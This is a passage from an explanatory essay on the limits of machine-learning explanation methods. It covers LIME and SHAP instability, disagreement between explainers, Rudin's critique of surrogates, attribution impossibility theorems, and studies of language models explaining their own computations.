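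Noise on this scale can hide real changes. Patel rounded everyone's age to the middle of a range before passing it to the same forest, using six different sets of ranges. Kernel SHAP's credit for age changed by more than its usual noise in all six cases, while LIME's did so in only two. With the coarsest equal-width ranges, 94% of people had an unusually large change in Kernel SHAP's credit for age but kept the same predicted class. Some of that change was appropriate, because the forest received a different age. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a list of only those features would usually not show the change.

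Using more samples is the obvious way to reduce chance variation. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee for text requires a number of samples that can grow with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words could multiply the samples needed by 512. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough, since results from 5,000 samples matched their theory well on reviews with about 30 distinct words.

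Another remedy is to repeat the explanation and report the spread as an error bar. With 100 variants per run, the lender's explanation would give x1 and x2 each a coefficient of 0.5 ± 0.05, so the reader would have no basis for ranking one above the other. Ten runs take ten times as many queries as one, but fewer may be enough to measure the spread. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs gave somewhat misleading results on one dataset.

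Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but the explanation still depends on which seed was chosen. Planning the sample is a better way to get repeatable results. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical design of experiments to select informative combinations in advance, so that the explanation depends less on random draws. In the three-feature model, using each of the eight patterns once removes the noise, but with many features any plan has to leave most patterns out. None of these remedies fixes a poor choice of kernel width or ranges.

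### Inputs the target never met

LIME's default sampling for tables draws each feature separately, so features that are strongly correlated in the data vary independently in the variants. Suppose that in a lender's records, everyone with a full-time job (x1) has recent payslips (x2), and nobody else does. A neural network trained on these records scores applicants with both at 0.8 and applicants with neither at 0.2. No applicant in the records has only one, so the network's scores for such applicants depend on chance in training. Suppose they are 0.9 for a job without payslips and 0.1 for payslips without a job.

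If LIME gives all four combinations equal weight, half of its evidence comes from cases that were not in the network's training data. The coefficient on x1 is the average of 0.8 and 0.9 minus the average of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.7. The coefficient on x2 is −0.1, so payslips appear to count slightly against an applicant. If the lender retrained the network and the scores of 0.9 and 0.1 swapped, the two coefficients would also swap, even though no real applicant's score would change.

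Aas and colleagues, whose work Patel summarises, showed that assuming independence makes Shapley values inaccurate when features depend on each other, and proposed conditional alternatives. Suppose an applicant has both features, and half of the background records have both while half have neither. A marginal average gives Shapley values of 0.35 for x1 and −0.05 for x2. A conditional average, which never uses a case with only one of the features, gives 0.15 to each, both before and after the retraining.

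This takes a lot of data. If ten yes/no features are known, an explainer needs records that match on all ten to fill in the rest. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over the combinations, only about ten will match, so in practice the explainer needs a separate statistical model of how the features depend on each other, and that model can be wrong. A conditional average can also credit a feature that the target ignores, as it did with the co-signer. A linear surrogate fitted only to realistic variants can make the same mistake, because any two coefficients that add up to 0.6 fit equally well.

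Filling hidden patches with realistic, generated image content may also make image explanations less repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran three methods ten times on each of 100 images and measured how well the patch rankings agreed across runs, with 1 for complete agreement. LIME scored 0.889. LILI and LIME-G, which fill patches this way, scored 0.852 and 0.723.

### Disagreement between explainers

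Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explainers. Twenty-two almost always used more than one on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found disagreements. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different explainers weren't comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

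Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two explainers list features in order of importance. One lists income (+), debts (−) and age (+), and the other lists debts (−), income (+) and age (−).

| Measure | What it compares | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Which features are in the top k | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position | 1/3 |
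| Sign agreement | Features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The two orderings as a whole | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The order within each pair of features | 2/3 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models of tabular, text and image data. They used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but the network had only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three, and random lists would share 71% on average. On news text, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer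 than one in ten of the top 11 words.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to compare pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. The participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, they described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know.

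Krishna and colleagues suggest that explainers may disagree more on complex models because each makes different errors in approximating the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues instead that many reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities. For example, two exact methods rank the features of f = 3·x1 + x2 differently at the input (1, 10). The gradient is 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so it ranks x1 first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 for x1 and 10 for x2, which ranks x2 first.

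The second account fits the results better. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input. Agreement between these two groups was poor. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP both score patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

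Local surrogates can differ in the same way. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares where six of them sample. LIME samples around the input, whereas GSLS samples around the nearest point with the opposite output. GSLS therefore seems more useful to someone who wants to know how to get a refusal reversed.

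When two explainers disagree, it makes sense to check first whether they explain the same output, use the same features, and treat absent features the same way, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the target model so that explainers agree on it. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that either explanation is right.

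### What internal access changes

Some explainers that read a model's internals, such as plain gradients and Tree SHAP, have no sampling noise. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues tested explanations of models that classify malnutrition in Madagascar (*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, 2026). They added small random changes to the inputs and scored how stable the attributions were, where 1 means no change.

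| Target | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 (Tree SHAP) | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | 0.978 (Tree SHAP) | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 (Kernel SHAP) | 0.738 |

SHAP was more stable only where it could use the trees' internal structure. But the test was small, with 30 inputs from a dataset of 253 records. The XGBoost score also overstates SHAP's stability, because Tree SHAP assigned zero to every feature for some inputs, and an all-zero explanation is very stable.

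Settings and chance also affect explainers that read a model's internals. SmoothGrad uses the model's gradients, but the user still has to choose how much noise to add, which plays the same role as LIME's kernel width. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reports Agarwal and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous data give the same explanations on average if they draw their noise from the same distribution. Because SmoothGrad draws its noisy copies at random, its results also vary between runs.

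Internal access also doesn't remove the problem of unrealistic inputs. An exact calculation of the payslip network's Shapley values would still give 0.35 and −0.05 if it mixed features from different records, because the network really does produce the accidental scores of 0.9 and 0.1. But many trees store training counts, and an explainer with internal access can use them to flag an attribution that depends on leaves with very few examples.

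## If a surrogate matches the target's outputs, what has been learned about the target?

Suppose a surrogate is fitted with sensible settings and plenty of samples, and it matches the target on every input tested. The target's outputs on those inputs were already known, so the remaining questions are what the target would do with other inputs and how it arrives at its answers. The match is decent evidence about similar inputs, but much weaker evidence about how the target works, because very different calculations can produce the same outputs.

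### Missing queries and identical functions

Three formulas give the same output as the three-feature model on every yes/no input, but differ if features can take values in between.

| Formula | Both present | Only one present | Neither present | x1 = x2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| min(x1, x2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single query at (0.5, 0.5) shows which of the three formulas matches the target, so the only problem here was too few queries. With three yes/no features, eight queries cover every possible input. With continuous features, no finite number is enough unless something limits how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, querying the target at points d apart along that feature puts every output in between within L × d/2 of a recorded output.

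More queries can't help with the other problem. The formulas min(x1, x2) and x1 − max(0, x1 − x2) agree on every input, fractional or not. If x1 is smaller, the second formula subtracts nothing and gives x1. If x1 is larger, it subtracts the excess and gives x2. The two formulas therefore also have the same Shapley values and integrated gradients. Only someone with internal access can find out which one a target uses.

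This also happens with models people use in practice, such as random forests. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) showed how to build the smallest single tree that reproduces a random forest exactly. The tree runs one chain of tests, while the forest takes a vote. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) calls such a tree faithful because it reproduces the forest over the whole range of inputs, not only on samples. The tree has perfect fidelity in the sense used so far, but it still doesn't show how the forest voted. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this exact equivalence from "empirical fidelity", which is measured on a sample.

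An applicant who only wants to predict the lender's decisions can use either of two calculations with identical outputs, but an engineer who plans to change the model needs to know which one it performs. If the engineer deletes the part that computes max(0, x1 − x2), the output becomes x1 and debts no longer affect it. A model that computes min(x1, x2) directly has no such part to delete.

### A perfect score for an incomplete explanation

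A surrogate can match every label without showing how the target combines its features. The best linear fit to the lender that requires both features was −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. The fit to the lender that accepts either feature had the same weights, with a constant of 0.25. If each surrogate approves anyone who scores above 0.5, both match their lenders on every applicant, but the weights don't show whether a lender requires both features or only one.

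| Features present | Surrogate for the lender that requires both | Surrogate for the lender that accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.75, approve | 1.25, approve |
| Only one of them | 0.25, refuse | 0.75, approve |
| Neither | −0.25, refuse | 0.25, refuse |

Each surrogate agrees with its lender on every label. But the 100% agreement describes the whole surrogate, including the constant and the cut-off, while a bar chart shows only the weights, which are the same for both lenders. A fairer test would be whether someone who has only the chart can predict the target's decisions. Here they couldn't tell whether an applicant with one of the two features would be approved.

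### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The best-known attack on surrogates comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use models they can read in the first place. Her argument runs as follows, with the third step left implicit:

1. An explanation, as most people now use the word, is a separate model that should reproduce most of the target's behaviour.
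2. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the target, and nobody would need the target.
3. People do keep the target, because the surrogate can't replace it.
4. The surrogate must therefore be wrong on some inputs.
5. Readers don't know which explanations are wrong, so they can't trust the explanations, or the target either.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the claim that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere. He measures a function's complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the surrogate g has a clearly shorter program than the target f, then g must differ from f on at least one input. Otherwise g's program would also compute f, and f would be just as simple as g.

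The theorem is true almost by definition, and it is weaker than it sounds. It concerns the function a model computes, regardless of the model's size. A network with a million weights might compute only "1 if x1 and x2", and a one-line surrogate would then match it everywhere. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that nobody will ever submit.

Rudin's fifth step is the weakest. She gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the target 90% of the time, and concludes that a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. But anyone explaining a decision already knows the target's output, so they can discard the explanation if the surrogate's output differs. The bigger problem is that an explanation can be bad even when the outputs match. A surrogate that tests only for a stable income agrees with the lender about an applicant who has a stable income and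 low debts, but the reason it gives for the approval leaves out debts. So the surrogate can give bad reasons for well over 10% of decisions even when agreement is 90%.

Rudin herself is more concerned that a surrogate can match the target closely while using different features. In her example, ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

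A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score is 1 for people in the youngest of three age bands, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for everyone else. In the records, everyone in group A is in band 0 or band 2, and everyone in group B is in band 1. This linear surrogate matches every record exactly:

score = 0.5 − 0.5 × age band + 0.5 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

The target's score ignores group, but the surrogate uses it because a straight line in age can't follow the actual pattern, and the group term makes up the difference. The cause here is missing queries, since the surrogate and the target are different functions. For a young member of group B, the target gives 1 and the surrogate gives 0.5. Someone who can query the target could find this difference at once, but someone with only a file of past scores could not.

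Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems right for a surrogate fitted to a fixed file. The formula above correctly summarizes the records, and it misleads only readers who take it as an account of how the score works.

### Local use, and targets that nobody can replace

The argument that a perfect surrogate would make the target unnecessary assumes that both cover the same inputs, but a local surrogate covers only inputs near the one being explained. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which makes them exactly linear within each of many regions. A linear surrogate can therefore match such a network perfectly around one applicant and still be useless for deciding other applications, so it couldn't replace the network. However, the region may be tiny, and the applicant usually doesn't know where it ends.

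Another reply is that some targets have no readable replacement. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) says that people use separate explainers for tasks where a readable model would lose a lot of accuracy, such as recognising images or translating. In those cases, a surrogate with some errors may be the only readable model available.

Rudin disputes how common such tasks are. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team more, because it exposed errors in the data. But she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision.

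The two sides are therefore mostly thinking of different tasks. If a small surrogate has very high fidelity to a lender's model on a table of loan applications, that is a good reason to test whether it could replace the model. No small surrogate comes close to replacing a language model. Rudin's argument also leaves out researchers outside a company, who can't replace its model, however good the alternative, but may still need to know what the model does.

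### Rationalisation or idealisation?

In 2021, Babic and colleagues called the apparent advantage of surrogate explanations "fool's gold". In their view, a separate model supplies after-the-fact reasons, which need not be the actual reasons for the output, and leaves people with a false sense of understanding. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection. As he restates it, surrogates don't compute the same function as the target and match its outputs imperfectly, and a model with both faults probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

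Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but argues that they can still provide understanding, because respected scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. No such gas exists, yet students who learn the law understand something about real gases.

His other example is further from reality. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by treating it as a repeated game, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and always interacts in pairs. These assumptions leave out complications that affect real bats, which makes the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

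Fleisher finds three benefits in such deliberate falsehoods, and argues that LIME's surrogates have all of them:

- **Simplicity.** A person could work through a linear surrogate with pen and paper.
- **Flagging.** Setting a quantity to an obviously false value, such as zero attraction between molecules, signals that it makes little difference. LIME does something similar when it greys out part of a photograph.
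- **Focus.** A model can leave out real causes to isolate the one of interest. LIME concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the ones an applicant could make.

The ideal gas law is useful partly because physicists know where it fails. They can check it against the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the attraction between molecules and for their size. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the two equations agree to within half a percent. At the same temperature but a fiftieth of the volume, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. Users of a local surrogate have no comparable guide unless someone measures its fidelity at different distances from the input.

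The comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so the gas law's zero for that attraction is plainly deliberate. Someone who sees a weight of zero in a LIME chart can't tell whether the target ignores the feature, whether LIME dropped it to stay within a limit on the number of features, or whether LIME's choice of ranges cancelled a strong effect. The gas law has also held up in many experiments, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for every input, and often nobody tests it beyond the variants used to fit it.

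Fleisher's case is stronger than he makes it in one respect, though, because a claim about the target is easier to test than a claim about bat evolution. Anyone with query access can change an input and see what the target does. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes a surrogate as "a model of a model" and argues that it has scientific value only after this kind of validation. The linear surrogate for the lender that requires both features, used with its cut-off, correctly predicts that an applicant with both would be refused after losing either one. Read as a list of weights, it suggests that gaining a stable income always adds 0.5, which is false for someone with high debts. A few queries are enough to find out which questions the distorted model answers correctly.

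Fleisher concedes that explainers often disagree, that attackers can fool some of them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing in principle rules out understanding a target through a surrogate that works differently. That seems correct, but one must still show that a particular surrogate is good enough for a particular question, and high average fidelity doesn't show this.

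*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which studies explanations for the detection of fake reviews, warns against two extremes: reasons that reflect the model but that nobody can use, and readable stories with little connection to what the model did. It also describes the view that an explanation's value lies in the meaning people take from it. That is a reasonable way to judge whether an explanation helps someone, but people can find a false story helpful, so their approval isn't evidence about the target.

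### The impossibility theorems

Exact Shapley values avoid some of these objections, because calculating them doesn't require a surrogate that might mismatch the target. But they can still fail to answer the questions people use them for. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider two such questions: whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on that feature at all near a given input.

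Their main theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the base value and the attributions add up to the target's output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the target is a sum of curves, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

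A case with one feature shows the problem. Suppose income runs from 0 to 1, the background applicants are spread evenly across it, and the applicant's income is 0.75. One lender's score equals income. Another lender's score is 0 up to an income of 0.25, rises linearly to 1 at an income of 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.5 at an income of 1.

| | Score rises throughout | Score rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|
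| Score at an income of 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average score over the background | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value for income | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, from a baseline of zero income | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Effect of a small rise in income | Score goes up | Score goes down |

Both methods give this applicant the same number in either case, so neither number shows whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen in a rich enough class of models. For any attribution value, the class contains a model that matches the target near the applicant and has that value, because the model's behaviour far from the applicant can be adjusted to produce it.

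To state the theorem, suppose a user has a rule that takes an attribution and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models that rise, of correctly deciding "rising". Its sensitivity is the same thing for the models that fall. Then for every possible rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee to do better than guessing. The theorem needs several conditions:

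- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input. (A similar result holds for features with more than a few separate values, but not for yes/no features.)
- The background data must include values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible targets must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them these attributions do reveal the target's behaviour.
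- The rule must work for every model in the class, and the user knows nothing else about the target.

One objection to the last condition is that trained models may rarely be so awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a very simple family of models, in which the problem is not confined to worst cases. One example is f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, with background values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The slope at that input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The SHAP value is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this error rate is between a quarter and a half for families like this one.

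They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, explained 20 inputs per dataset, and checked the answers by changing one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were about small changes, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results matter less because each feature was a single pixel, and people seldom need to know the effect of one pixel.

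Reading a model's internals doesn't exempt a method from the theorem. The theorem applies to integrated gradients, which uses a network's gradients, and to a network's exact Shapley values, however a program calculates them. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. The plain gradient always shows whether the output responds to a small enough change, but it can mislead about larger ones, as it did for the smooth threshold unit.

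Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the question to the target directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to δ ever moves the output by ε or more. With n random queries in that range, there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. Even with the same limit on L, SHAP and integrated gradients aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. So a few well-chosen queries can reveal more than an exact attribution, without a surrogate.

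### Results from 2025 and 2026

A different impossibility arises when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. The central argument takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

Suppose full-time jobs and recent payslips nearly always occur together. Two training runs might then produce equally accurate networks, one relying on the job and the other on the payslips. A faithful ranking has to put first whichever feature the network relies on more, so it isn't stable across runs. Declaring a tie keeps the ranking stable but leaves the pair unordered. This trade-off limits what a ranking can reveal about the data or about models in general. The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete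 ranking for one fixed network, because that ranking doesn't need to stay the same after retraining.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a broader result for one fixed target in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask whether an explanation lets the reader rule anything out. They start with every model the target could be, given what the reader knows, and keep those that produce the observed output. Then they keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step reduces the number of output patterns the remaining models can produce on some sample of other inputs.

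Their results cover four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual, in the table, is an input that gets the opposite output.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the target could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and in how fast it can change |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, for a rule with precision below 100% | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule's precision is 100% |
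| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or no closer input gets the opposite output |

The result for SHAP holds because Shapley values depend only on the target's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. Those inputs can be far from the one being explained, but if the features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares a value with it exactly. A deep enough tree can therefore give that person any output without changing the explanation. This remains true for any finite number of explanations.

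"Uninformative" here means that the reader can't rule out any pattern of outputs with certainty. An engineer who knows how trained models usually behave might still draw a conclusion that is probably right, but Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. They are concerned with high-risk decisions, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanation.

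The positive results are also weaker than they look. A tree with a maximum depth of 20 can have more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to read, yet its SHAP values count as informative. The proof requires a sample large enough to use up all of the tree's leaves, and shows only that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs on that sample. The theorems distinguish explanations that rule out something from those that rule out nothing, but they don't measure how much an explanation rules out, which Günther and colleagues say is the next step.

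They also conjecture informally that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. This gives Rudin's position some support, but it doesn't show that a readable model could replace the original, because a model can be simple in the theorems' sense and still be far too complicated to read.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra information with an explanation, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. For the lender that requires both features, the rule "x1 and x2 present" is informative once someone shows that it has no exceptions. Koriche and colleagues pointed out that a program that reads a decision tree's structure can prove this efficiently. Internal access therefore doesn't by itself make a SHAP value more informative, but for some models it can provide a guarantee that does.

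## Can one language model explain another as well as it explains itself?

No small surrogate can match a large language model, but a second language model can learn to answer questions about it in English. Like other learned explainers, the second model needs training on examples, and that training has to start from an existing model. The obvious choice is a copy of the target model, which already contains everything the target has learned.

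According to the privileged access hypothesis, a copy of the target model has an advantage in explaining it that no other model can match. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable version: a model trained to explain its own internal computations will be more accurate than a different model trained to explain them. To test this, researchers train two explainers on the same examples, one starting from a copy of the target and the other from a different model. If the copy does better on new questions, it may be using knowledge that isn't in the examples. It may also just be better at explaining models in general, so a careful test repeats the comparison with the other model as the target.

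### Predicting a model's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test on predictions rather than explanations. They asked each model about the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, a model that would complete "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd" should answer "i" when asked for the second character of its completion. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The training questions came from six datasets and the test questions from six others.

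Before training, the models were about as accurate at predicting themselves as they would have been by always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. The researchers ruled out a shortage of training examples as the cause of this gap.

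They suggest that the mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes what it would write and then reads off the relevant property. Models were poor at predicting properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help on related tasks. Self-simulation would also let a model report what it would write without any information about what causes that output, so these results provide little evidence about how well a model can explain itself.

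### Three tasks about the target's workings

Li and colleagues used three tasks that are closer to explanation. For each task, they first obtained the correct answers by another method and then trained the explainer to reproduce them.

| Task | What the explainer receives | What it has to state | Where the training answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | A vector from the target's activations | What kind of text activates it | Existing descriptions in a public database |
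| Activation patching | A text, a position in it, and a vector from the target's activations on another text | Whether swapping in the vector changes the target's output, and to what | Swaps carried out inside the target |
| Hint removal | A multiple-choice question with a hint | Whether the target's answer changes without the hint, and to what | The target's answers with and without the hint |

If E is the correct explanation and q is the question, training minimises

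L = −average over q of log p(E | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to E.

In the first two tasks, the explainer receives activations, as an activation oracle does. The meaning of an activation depends on the model that produced it, so a copy of the target starts with an advantage in interpreting it. Only the hint task resembles fitting a surrogate to inputs and outputs.

For that task, Li and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" to questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. The target was Qwen3-8B, and the training set had about 12,600 questions. The explainer sees the question and the hint but not the target's answer. Its response counts as an exact match only if it correctly states both whether the answer would change and which letter the target would choose without the hint.

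A trained copy of Qwen3-8B scored 83.4%, a trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without this training scored 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, even though removing the hint changed the answer on two thirds of the test questions. Even the target model therefore has to learn to report on itself.

With the roles swapped, the copy still won, but by much less.

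| Target | Qwen3-8B as explainer | Llama-3.1-8B as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 63.8% |

Suppose each score is the sum of the explainer's general skill, how easy the target is to explain, and a bonus when a model explains itself. The bonus is then half of (83.4 + 63.8 − 58.1 − 56.7), or about 16 points, and Qwen is about 9 points better than Llama as a general explainer. The 25-point gap between the two explainers when Qwen is the target includes both amounts, so it overstates what a model gains by explaining itself.

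Part of the copy's advantage probably comes from having to name the letter. A copy of Qwen can do this by answering the question itself, since it will tend to make the same mistakes as the target. Llama would have to learn from the training examples which mistakes Qwen makes across dozens of subjects. The narrower question of whether the hint mattered is closer to what people usually want from an explanation. On that question, when Qwen was the target, the F1 scores were 87.0 for Qwen and 70.5 for Llama. When Llama was the target, the gap was only 74.2 for Llama to 71.3 for Qwen.

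In the patching task, swapping an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change the target's answer from France to Italy. The copies won in both directions here too, by 64.0% to 54.1% with Qwen as the target and by 48.6% to 41.7% with Llama. Their head start in reading activations doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Li and colleagues trained the copies without the vector, they still scored 59.9% and 45.2%, which is more than the outside models scored with it. (Each prompt lists the possible answers, so an explainer can often guess the outcome without the vector.)

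### A copy of the target or a close relative?

A copy has the target's own weights, but it also resembles the target more than any unrelated model does, and that resemblance alone could explain the results. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) raised a similar objection to Binder and colleagues' work. They argued that differences in training data or in what models tend to learn could make a model better at predicting itself than at predicting another model, even without introspection.

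The feature-description task helps separate the two possibilities, because Li and colleagues included close relatives of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, among the explainers. Each explainer received a vector in place of a word and described it. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that, much like a transcoder, splits activations into more readable features. A judge model compared each description with the one in the database. In a harder test on whole activations, another model used the description to predict where the vector would be active, and the score was 100 times the correlation between predicted and real activity.

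| Explainer | Judge's score on new features | Score on whole activations | Similarity of its activations to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 | Identical before training |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | Not applicable |

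Llama-3-8B, the target's predecessor, did as well as the copy on both tests. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a related instruction-tuned model beat the copy, 57.1 to 43.5. So the results on this task give no evidence of information that only the target has. Li and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's.

The larger Llama model's results show that much of the gap comes from translating between the two models' activations. Its activations contain more numbers than the target's, so it needs a learned map between them. For the scores in the table, Li and colleagues trained this map in advance to align the two models' activations. When the map started from random numbers instead, the same model scored only 63.9 and 12.6.

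More training examples also narrowed the gap between the copy and Qwen. With 1,024 features per layer, under 1% of the full training set, the copy led by roughly 30 points on the judge's score, and with the full set it led by six. A copy therefore seems to be the better choice when examples are scarce, but a close relative may do just as well. Li and colleagues compared only two explainers on the hint task, so their results don't show whether a close relative of Qwen3-8B would have scored closer to 83% or to 58%.

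### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps someone predict what the target will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, the model reads a description of an employee and predicts whether the person will leave the company soon. The second question in each pair describes an employee who differs in at most two features.

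The model answers the first question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and guesses how the first model will answer the other question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes prediction worse. For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 71.2% to 81.4%, about 36% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

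The average includes some failures. The gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations produced a gain of −30%.

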